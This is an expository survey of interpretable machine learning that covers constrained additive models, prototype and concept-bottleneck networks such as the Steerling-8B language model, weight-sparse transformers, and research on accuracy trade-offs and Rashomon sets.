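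The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model. It builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees that use only that feature. The algorithm cycles through the features many times. At each feature, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds the tree to that feature's curve. Each tree is a step function, so the finished curve is also a step function, often with many steps.

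EBM can then add functions of two features, by default five times as many as there are features. For a bicycle rental dataset with 13 features, that means 65 heat maps on top of the 13 curves.

People read these plots to find mistakes. Rudin and colleagues retell a case from Caruana and colleagues in which an additive model of health records showed that patients with asthma did better than others, probably because doctors knew these patients were at higher risk and gave them better care. A reader is more likely to notice a pattern like that in one clear plot than among dozens of irregular ones.

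Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes this objection to EBM and similar models. Their heat maps have such irregular contours and sharp local changes that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the domain, even though every part of the model is visible. Koike's remedy is to allow only one simple shape for each pair of features, a single smooth hill or valley:

f(z) = a · exp(−d(z)²/2).

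Here z is a person's position on the heat map, a is the height of the hill (negative for a valley), and d is the distance from its centre, measured in widths. The hill can be tilted and can have a different width in each of four directions. Eight numbers describe the shape, and the algorithm learns them together with the choice of features.

Koike's example uses three such terms to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first is a hill over women in first class, the second a valley over older passengers in third class, and the third a small hill over women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the constant was −0.010 and the three terms were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. They add up to −1.92, almost all of it from the valley, which gives a predicted survival chance of about 13%.

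With 15 terms, BAM was roughly as accurate as additive models without pairs, but EBM with pairs beat it on five of six datasets. Koike judged the plots by eye and did not test whether other people could read or check them. Several hills can overlap on the same feature, so a reader who wants the full effect of age may have to combine several maps. A hill also goes up and then down, so it doesn't suit a model in which risk must never fall with age. Koike leaves monotonic shapes to future work.

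*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the curves in another way. For a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm uses statistical tests to pick at most one low and one high threshold for each numerical feature. On records of patients with liver disease, one flag marks a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the 62 patients with this flag, 58% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% overall. A doctor can say that rule aloud, which is hard to do with a curve. The standard version, which has no terms for pairs of features, was slightly less accurate than an EBM without them on all six classification datasets.

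### Letting a foundation model choose the pairs

Another way to limit the number of heat maps is to choose the pairs better. EBM normally uses a greedy method called FAST, which ranks pairs by how much they would reduce the remaining error. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, take the choice from a much larger model. Their method, TabDistill, uses TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on large numbers of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table straight away. It works as follows:

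1. Give TabPFN the dataset.
2. For each example, hide different combinations of features and record how the prediction changes. A separate algorithm works out which groups of features have a joint effect beyond their individual ones.
3. Count how often each group turns up across the examples and keep the most frequent.
4. Fit an EBM with those groups as its extra terms.

Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 examples and 10 features. They ranked nine ways of choosing the terms by the accuracy of the resulting EBM. On the regression datasets, when the model could have only one extra term, TabDistill's average rank was 1.8 and FAST's was 3.6. With eight terms, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. The choice of method therefore matters most for short models, which are the ones people can read. But FAST had the better average AUC rank on the classification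 datasets with five or six terms. Average ranks don't show how large the improvements were.

TabDistill can also pick groups of three features. For the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, it chose longitude, latitude and model type, because the regional pattern of prices differed between sport models and the rest. FAST considers only pairs, so it couldn't have found this interaction. The three-way term is harder to read, though, because it doesn't fit on one heat map.

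Jia and colleagues acknowledge that TabDistill is slow on large datasets and can pass on spurious interactions from TabPFN. It also depends on a post-hoc explanation of a black box, which Rudin distrusts. But the explanation only suggests which terms to include. EBM then fits those terms to the real data, and TabPFN isn't used for the final predictions. A wrong suggestion may add an unnecessary heat map or reduce accuracy, but it can't misrepresent how the finished model works.

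## Applying the formulation to neural networks and language models

Limiting the number of inputs doesn't help with images or text, because a single pixel or word fragment means little on its own. Researchers have to constrain something inside the network instead. The loss is still the prediction error, for instance on a bird's species or a missing word.

### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. An ordinary image network first divides the picture into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same kind that belongs to one class, such as one species of bird. The network then finds the patch closest to each prototype, turns the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores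 for each class.

In outline, training solves

min over f of average loss + C₁ · (distance to the nearest prototype of the right species) − C₂ · (distance to the nearest prototype of any other species).

The C₁ term pulls patches into clusters around the prototypes of their own species, and the C₂ term pushes them away from the prototypes of other species. Both are soft constraints, so training can leave a few pictures badly placed if that improves the network's predictions.

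The hard constraint is that every prototype must be a patch from a real training picture of its species. Without this constraint, training would leave each prototype as a list of numbers that nobody could view as an image. The algorithm therefore stops at intervals and replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch, which a birdwatcher can see as part of a photograph. A final penalty shrinks the weights between prototypes and other species, so that the classification relies mostly on what the bird resembles.

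Chen and colleagues trained the network on 200 species with ten prototypes each. It classified one test photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker, with these scores:

| Red-bellied woodpecker prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Third-best match | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Everything else | | | 15.807 |
| Total | | | 32.736 |

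The red-cockaded woodpecker, a similar species, got only 16.886 points. Its best-matching prototype had a similarity of 2.452.

The last step is a scoring system, but it has 2,000 features and awkward decimals. A deep network computes the features, and nobody can follow how it gets 6.499 for the head. Rudin and colleagues would call this model partially interpretable.

### Whether matching patches look alike to people

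The explanation "this head looks like that head" is useful only if the network's measure of similarity matches the reader's. In 2021 Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They altered a bird's stomach in a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then matched the stomach to a prototype of a head. That error requires a deliberate attack, but in another experiment ordinary JPEG compression, which hardly alters how a photograph looks, also changed which prototypes the network rated as similar.

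In their 2022 study *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked, and the ratings often disagreed with the network's scores. In a deep image network, the numbers that describe a highlighted patch also depend on pixels outside it, so a box around the head can leave out part of what produced the match.

The repairs mostly add terms to the objective. For a network that assesses breast lesions, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues had radiologists mark the relevant part of some training scans, and penalised prototypes that responded to anything outside it. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues in 2023, trains on two altered copies of each picture and penalises the network if the same patch matches different prototypes in the two copies. This addresses the compression problem fairly directly. Neither repair shows whether the network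 matched two birds' heads because of colour, shape or beak, which a birdwatcher may need to know before accepting the match.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model answers that question by giving each internal feature a name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on knee X-rays, among other pictures. The network first estimates concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. Training minimises

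average loss on the severity + C · (average loss on the concepts).

The second loss requires someone to label the concepts in the training data. The hard constraint is the bottleneck, because the X-ray can affect the prediction only through the concepts.

A doctor can also correct the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severity is 0.5 + 1.2 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing, and that the network estimates 0.1 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, so the predicted severity is 1.34. If the doctor sees a spur that the network missed, she changes 0.1 to 1 and the prediction rises to 2.42. She couldn't do this with a saliency map, because it only highlights pixels and gives her no estimates to change.

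The weakness of this design is leakage. An estimate is a number such as 0.9, not a yes or no, so the model can learn to use its decimal places to carry information that has nothing to do with spurs. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with handwritten digits. They gave a model only two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and tested whether it could tell odd from even among the other digits. Both concepts are false for all of those digits, so the model should have been guessing, but it did clearly better than chance.

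*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how leakage makes explanations misleading. If a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, the model's arithmetic correctly shows how much that concept affected the output, but the label doesn't reveal that gender was part of it. Leakage also makes corrections less reliable, because a user who overwrites the concept's value to fix a mistake also deletes the hidden information.

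Koh and colleagues' safest version trains the final step on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates, so that it never learns to use the extra decimals in those estimates. But the model can then use only what the labels cover. A few radiological signs may be enough for a knee X-ray, but no list of concepts covers everything that people write about.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

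Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck near its output. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which Julius Adebayo and Aya Ismail co-founded. Adebayo supervised the project. The company released the model in February 2026 and published the full paper in August.

The model writes by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position, its 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would compute a score for every possible token directly from h. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

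h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones that it develops in training. Each has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting both groups' contributions. Since a token's score is a linear function of h, the score splits into the same parts, and a reader can see how many points each concept added. The linear form is a hard constraint, and so is the final version's cap of 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contributing at a time.

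The soft part of the objective is

average loss + C₁ · (concept loss) + C₂ · (reconstruction loss) + C₃ · (independence loss),

with all three weights set to 1.

The concept loss uses imprecise labels. A label might record that a short passage mentions cooking, but not at which word. Suppose the activations for cooking at three words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The model's probability that the passage mentions cooking is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 93%, and the loss compares this with the label. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to fill in what the named ones leave out of h, which keeps the residual small. The independence loss penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. During the main training run, these last two losses adjusted only the component that computes the unnamed concepts, not the network beneath it.

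To limit leakage, the training algorithm at first replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the labels, much as Koh and colleagues did. It later did this only half the time, and by the end it had stopped, because the model won't have labels when it is in use.

In Rudin's account, people who know the domain choose the constraints. Guide Labs had to cover every domain, so it automated the choice. One language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the roughly 500 million tags into concepts, and another model labelled the whole training text. In a study of 100 of these concepts, nine people saw only the words most typical of each concept. They judged the idea recognisable in 55% of their ratings and incoherent in 17%.

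Most of the concepts are topics. They can show that a sentence about a drug drew on pharmacology and a clinical tone. This helps someone who wants to know what the model was writing about, but it is much less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the model recommended one dose over another.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

The three parts always add up to h exactly, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. This holds for any language model and any set of concepts, including random ones. The concepts are informative only if the residual is small and the labels are right.

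Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share using the absolute value of each part's contribution to a token's score. On new text, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total, and the residual accounts for the rest. The measure does not separate named from unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share is at most 87.6%.

Such a share can be high even when named concepts contribute less than half of a token's score, or when the residual contributes half of it. Suppose the named concepts add 3 points, the unnamed ones 4 and the residual 1. The concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points. Now suppose the named concepts add 4 points, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. Measured by absolute size, the concepts' share is again 87.5%, but removing the residual would halve the score from 2 to 1.

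Evidence about the residual is mixed. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without one, it did considerably worse, scoring about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description. The experiments measure different things, since a model may need the residual while it is learning and rely on it less afterwards. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had described a design with no residual and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary models. The company later kept the residual, which suggests that a strict bottleneck reduced performance too much.

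Another language model checked the labels by rating how well each concept's name fitted the tokens the concept promotes. The average was 3.77 out of 5. The rating tests whether a concept affects the output as its name suggests, but it can't rule out that the activation also carries other information, as in the "sports" example.

Users can correct Steerling by adding a concept's list of numbers to the model's internal state, or subtracting it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the change, and the text became less fluent. Madsen and colleagues then added short training phases in which the model practised responding to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the text from 0.97 to 1.06. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 0.91 for the concept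 and 1.59 for quality. The change also enters at layers below the concept layer, so its full effect is harder to follow than that of the doctor's correction in the knee X-ray example.

The 32 layers are still unreadable. If Steerling's activation for "court trials" is 0.8, a reader can see exactly what it adds to the score for "verdict", but can't follow the calculation that produced 0.8. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and promise faithful answers only to specified questions about an output. The model can also use a gradient method to highlight the parts of a prompt that mattered, and it can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, though these may not be the passages that caused it.

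### What happened as the models grew

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept layer to find out whether the layer is a greater disadvantage in larger models. One kind predicts the next token, and the other fills in blanks as Steerling does. They trained several sizes of model at each of four compute budgets.

They describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. For the models with a concept layer, the factor is only 31. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes the final model, Steerling, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations.

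Within that range, the models with a concept layer improved slightly faster as compute grew. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer imposes a small fixed penalty, but they acknowledge that part of the faster improvement comes from the set-up. The list of concepts was the same length for every model, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, which put the smaller models at a greater disadvantage.

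A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably close for a model trained with about 250 times as much compute as the largest in the experiment, and it doesn't suggest a steeply growing penalty. Measuring the penalty directly would require a version of Steerling without the concept layer, trained on the same text.

The comparison with other companies' models is looser. Six open models of similar size had used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

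| Model | Average on seven tests, base model | Average on six tests, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10% below the average of the other six, the result the paper emphasises. After instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, the gap grows to about 26%. Both gaps reflect differences in compute and training data as well as the effect of the concept layer. Some of Steerling's weaknesses came from its first training run, which included little mathematics and code and hid too many of the tokens. A second, shorter run raised its score on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. The other six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison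 is weak evidence of how Steerling would perform against the strongest models of 2026.

More surprisingly, the small models became more interpretable with more compute on all four of the paper's measures. They detected concepts more accurately, the named and unnamed parts overlapped less, the residual's share fell, and the concepts matched their names better. In Steerling's training, however, the overlap rose sharply late in the main run, fell after a change to the independence loss, and then nearly doubled during instruction tuning. A larger model may therefore need further adjustment to keep its concepts separate.

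### Networks with few connections

Steerling's constraints apply near the output. Another approach constrains every layer, so that people can follow a calculation from the input onwards. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI with a hard limit on the number of connections:

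min over f of average loss, subject to (number of non-zero weights in f) ≤ L.

This method limits the number of nonzero weights in a network, just as the scoring systems limit the number of features. After each training step, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, and it gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

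The interpretability constraint can also be soft. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalises connections between neurons. It made networks more modular with little loss of accuracy, but only on small tasks.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do the task. They did this by minimising the error on the task plus a penalty on the circuit's size, with each neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

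One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component uses the first neuron to find where the mark was, and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
3. If the value is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, it writes a single one.

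The whole circuit has nine connections. When Gao and colleagues disabled the circuits and left the rest of the network running, performance on the tasks collapsed.

A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood the model, because it let them predict a mistake. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that this average would become too weak to register in a very long list. When they tested long lists, the full model did write one bracket where it needed two, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

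Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits for close study because they looked simple, so they are favourable cases. Each took about a day of a researcher's work. For harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things. Gao and colleagues also accept that freezing neurons at their average values is an imperfect test of whether the full model really uses a circuit.

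The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Steerling's concept layer, by contrast, adds only a few per cent to its parameters. Tightening the limit on non-zero weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of such weights. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model.

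They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned a translation between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A sparse model used in this way is a post-hoc explanation, because the ordinary model still makes the prediction.

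Later work has made the sparse models easier to interpret but has not removed the limit on their size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have meanings that can be described individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, but even the sparsest keeps only a tenth of them, about 42 million. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists two problems as unsolved, scaling past tens of millions of weights and the extra computation that sparse models need.

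## What the constraints cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less well than black boxes. Many people expect this trade-off, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated it with a graph when it announced a programme on explainable AI. The graph showed performance falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. Rudin objects that it has no units and was not based on data.

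An interpretability constraint can never lower the best possible loss on the training data, but it can raise or lower the error on new cases, depending on how much data there is and what the constraint rules out. Over a whole project, an interpretable model may also help people find mistakes in the data, and so lead to better predictions than a black box would.

### Training loss

Suppose F contains every model under consideration and G contains only those that meet the constraint. Every model in G is also in F, so

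min over f ∈ F of loss(f) ≤ min over f ∈ G of loss(f).

The same holds for a penalty, because the model that minimises the loss plus the penalty is still in F. The result holds only if the solver finds the true minimum. On the Monk 2 data, GOSDT's nine-leaf tree had a lower training error than CART's 16-leaf tree only because CART's greedy search missed better trees.

### Error on new cases

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out what a constraint does to the error on new cases without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody has sorted the models into interpretable ones and the rest. For the model that the algorithm picks, they write

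true risk = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the true risk of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra risk that comes from picking a different model because the training data are limited. A constraint can't reduce the approximation error, for the same reason that it can't reduce the best training loss, but it often reduces the estimation error because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

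Suppose a bank has 20 branches and records of five past loans from each. A flexible model predicts separately for each branch, based on what most of its five borrowers did, while a constrained model makes the same prediction for every branch, based on all 100 loans.

If the true default rate is 40% at every branch, the best prediction is that everyone will repay, and both models can make that prediction. But at any one branch there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five past borrowers defaulted. The flexible model then predicts default there and misclassifies 60% of that branch's future applicants. If instead the true rate is 30% at 15 branches and 70% at the other five, only the flexible model can predict repayment at the 15 and default at the five.

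| True default rates | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Expected error on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% everywhere | Flexible | 40.0% | 6.3% | 46.3% |
| 40% everywhere | Constrained | 40.0% | 0.3% | 40.3% |
| 30% or 70% | Flexible | 30.0% | 6.5% | 36.5% |
| 30% or 70% | Constrained | 40.0% | 0.2% | 40.2% |

The constraint lowers the error by six points if the branches are alike and raises it by almost four if they differ. With 50 loans from each branch instead of five, the flexible model's estimation error falls to about one point in the first case and almost to zero in the second. The constraint then lowers the error by only one point if the branches are alike, and raises it by ten if they differ. With more data, a constraint is less useful for reducing errors due to chance, and it adds more error if it hides a real difference.

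A constrained class can even lose its advantage in estimation error. Let c be the capacity of a class, a measure of how many patterns it can fit, and n the number of training examples. The usual bound on estimation error is proportional to √(c/n), but the bound can be proportional to c/n if the class contains an almost perfect model. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for a flexible class with a capacity of 100 that contains such a model, and about 0.03 for a constrained class with a capacity of 10 that doesn't.

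The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues requires that nobody uses the training data to decide which models count as interpretable. Modellers who follow Rudin's advice to fit many models, show them to experts and revise the constraints break this condition. They need fresh data to measure the final model's error.

### A constraint that makes learning harder

Dziugaite and colleagues also give a textbook example in which a constraint makes a good model harder to find. A bank might refuse anyone who fits at least one of three descriptions, such as "high debt and no guarantor". People can easily read such a rule, but even if a perfect one exists, no algorithm can reliably learn a rule of this form in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

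The problem becomes easy if the algorithm may return a longer rule. "A or B or C", where each letter stands for several conditions that must all hold, is equivalent to a long list of requirements of the form "u or v or w", with one condition each from A, B and C. An algorithm can start with every possible triple and remove each one that some refused applicant fails to satisfy. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 conditions, counting each feature's absence as well as its presence, and 40³ = 64,000 triples. The algorithm finishes quickly, but thousands of triples may remain, too many for anyone to read.

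The bank can learn the short, readable rule from less data than the long one, if it has enough computing power. The number of examples that guarantees a good result grows in proportion to the number of features for the short rule, and with the cube of that number for the long one.

### The New York manhole project

Comparisons between algorithms usually keep the data fixed. In real projects, people look at the first results, correct the data, change the features and try again. Rudin and colleagues are referring to this whole process when they say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

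Rudin's main example is the New York power grid, which she began working on in 2007. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions using data that included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets, electrical cable records going back to the nineteenth century, and the results of a new inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that complex methods such as boosting, which combines many small models, did no better than logistic regression.

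The larger gains came from showing the logistic regressions to the power engineers. Their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem, and interpreting the results exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used features that the team had developed along the way.

This is one participant's account. Rudin doesn't quantify the improvement, and no second team tried the same project with black boxes. Once the data were clean, a black box trained on them might also have done well. The case is therefore better evidence for using interpretable models during development than for keeping one as the final model.

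Rudin also argues that people make mistakes when they enter data into a model after it has been developed. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of completed forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule that needs only three facts. Many of these errors won't change the prediction, but some will, and a benchmark that uses the same recorded data for every model won't reveal the difference.

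### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman also thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this view, because if a dataset has many good models, some of them are probably simple.

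Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the observation into a definition. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + θ },

where f* is the model in F with the lowest training loss and θ is the margin. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose training error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class, that is the fraction of its models that are near-best. For an infinite class, the modeller has to measure volumes instead, and may give some functions more weight than others.

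The ratio depends on how one counts the models. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, ten cases are spread along a line from 0 to 1, and each model predicts "yes" up to some cut-off and "no" beyond it. The cut-offs that make at most two mistakes cover 40% of the line, so the ratio is 0.4. But many cut-offs make identical predictions for the ten cases. Only three of the 11 different sets of predictions have at most two mistakes, so by this count the ratio is 3/11, or about 0.27. Adding a copy of an existing feature can also change the ratio, although it adds no information. A ratio of 0.4 for trees and 0.2 for linear models therefore doesn't mean that trees suit the data twice as well.

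### From many good models to a simple one

The argument that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model runs as follows:

1. If the set is large, it contains a ball, meaning some complicated function together with every function in the class within a distance δ of it.
2. Simple functions approximate complicated ones, so some simple function lies within δ of the one at the centre.
3. That simple function is in the ball, and therefore in the Rashomon set.

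If the set has room for four separate balls, it contains at least four simple models.

Suppose a model predicts risk with a curve that rises from 0% to 100% with age. A step function with ten levels, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, can stay within five percentage points of any such curve. If every function within five points of the curve is accurate enough, so is this step function. A step function with two levels, at 25% and 75%, may differ from the curve by up to 25 points, so it is guaranteed to be accurate enough only if every function within 25 points of the curve is.

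The theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from a single source, and that the class and the data are bounded so that the volumes are finite. They also assume that the near-best models form a ball. A large volume alone doesn't guarantee this, because the set can consist of many separate regions. Most importantly, the simple class must approximate the complicated one closely enough that a ball of that size contains a simple model.

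That last assumption can fail badly. Suppose people have ten yes-or-no features, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the outcome is "yes" when a person has exactly one of the first two features. More than 10²³ models agree with this rule on at least 99% of the combinations. But every additive model gets at least a quarter of the combinations wrong, because for any fixed values of the other eight features, it can classify at most three of the four combinations of the first two correctly. A decision tree with four leaves gets everything right. A large number of good models therefore doesn't help a bank that insists on an additive model if no additive model is close to any of them.

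Measuring the Rashomon set directly is often impractical, so Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick test in which the modeller runs several different standard algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a slow search for a sparse model is more likely to succeed. The test is only a guide, because the algorithms could also perform alike if they all missed the same pattern.

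In experiments on 52 datasets, they gradually enlarged the class, for example by allowing deeper trees. In every dataset, the best training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Then the error hardly changed while the ratio fell, because most of the added models were poor. The point where the error levelled off was often a good place to stop, since the class was flexible enough to fit the data but still fairly small.

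### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Rudin and her colleagues trace large Rashomon sets back to noise in the outcomes. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on events that no dataset contains, such as whether they find a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. They describe a path with four steps:

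1. Noise makes the loss vary more from one example to the next.
2. This widens the likely gap between the training error and the true error.
3. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are near-best.

If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, the variance of its 0–1 loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If random noise flips 20% of the labels, the measured error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance always rises if each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. They extend the result to noise that varies between groups and to noise near the decision boundary.

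For the second step, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set (the models whose true risk is near the best) satisfies

true risk − training risk ≤ (2/3n) · log(M/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) · log(M/δ) ).

M is the number of models in that set and σ² is the highest variance among them. With 1,000 loans, 1,100 such models and 95% confidence, the increase in variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the bound from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points. M and σ² depend on the true risks, so nobody can compute this bound for real data, and it shows only the direction of the effect.

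The rest of the evidence for the path is mostly experimental. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees. They also found that simpler classes had higher Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and proved this for decision trees of different depths under further assumptions. But the ratio compares models only with the best one in their own class, so the analyst has to rely on cross-validation to find out whether the simpler class leaves out a better model.

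*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that noise forces the user to simplify even if a complex process generated the data. Whether it does depends on how much data there is. In the example with 20 branches, even the best model can't predict 30% of the outcomes. With five loans from each branch, the constraint already lowers accuracy by almost four points, and with 50 it lowers it by ten. Noise increases the amount of data a complicated model needs to outperform a simpler one, but it doesn't remove the pattern that the complicated model could learn.

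Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label involves no chance and a very complicated network can keep improving. She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems without noise.

### Listing every near-best tree

For sparse decision trees, a modeller can check directly whether good simple models exist, without relying on a general theorem. Rudin points to a 2022 method by Xin, Zhong and colleagues that finds all the near-best trees for a dataset, meaning those whose objective is within a set margin of the best. The main idea is a small change to branch and bound, in which the solver discards a partial model only when its lower bound exceeds the best objective so far plus the margin.

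The bank's 16 rule lists from the CORELS example show the difference. With C at 0.02, the ordinary search threw out the lists with three rules because none could get below 0.14, while the best list had an objective of 0.12. With a margin of 0.02, the solver has to keep them, and it finds these four lists:

| Order of the rules | Mistakes | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, high debt | 8 | 0.12 |
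| Guarantor, high debt, missed payment | 8 | 0.14 |
| Guarantor, missed payment, high debt | 8 | 0.14 |
| Missed payment, guarantor, high debt | 8 | 0.14 |

The Rashomon ratio is 4/16, with the margin applied to the loss plus the penalty. The three longer lists can all make the same predictions, so the bank has only two real options. These options differ over the eight applicants who missed a payment but don't have high debt, half of whom defaulted. The data don't show whether to lend to such people, so the bank could choose on other grounds.

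The solver also has to relax its other shortcuts. It can no longer treat two orderings as duplicates if the bank wants to see both, or drop a rule just because it improves accuracy by less than its penalty. Finding the full set can therefore take much longer than finding a single best tree. Additive models with continuous weights have infinitely many near-best versions, so software for them has to describe the set instead of listing every model in it.

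### Credit scoring and the FICO challenge

Credit scoring provided an early case against the Occam dilemma. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman's 2001 paper with his own results. All his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had fitted to the same data. Breiman answered that the company's algorithm was an exception.

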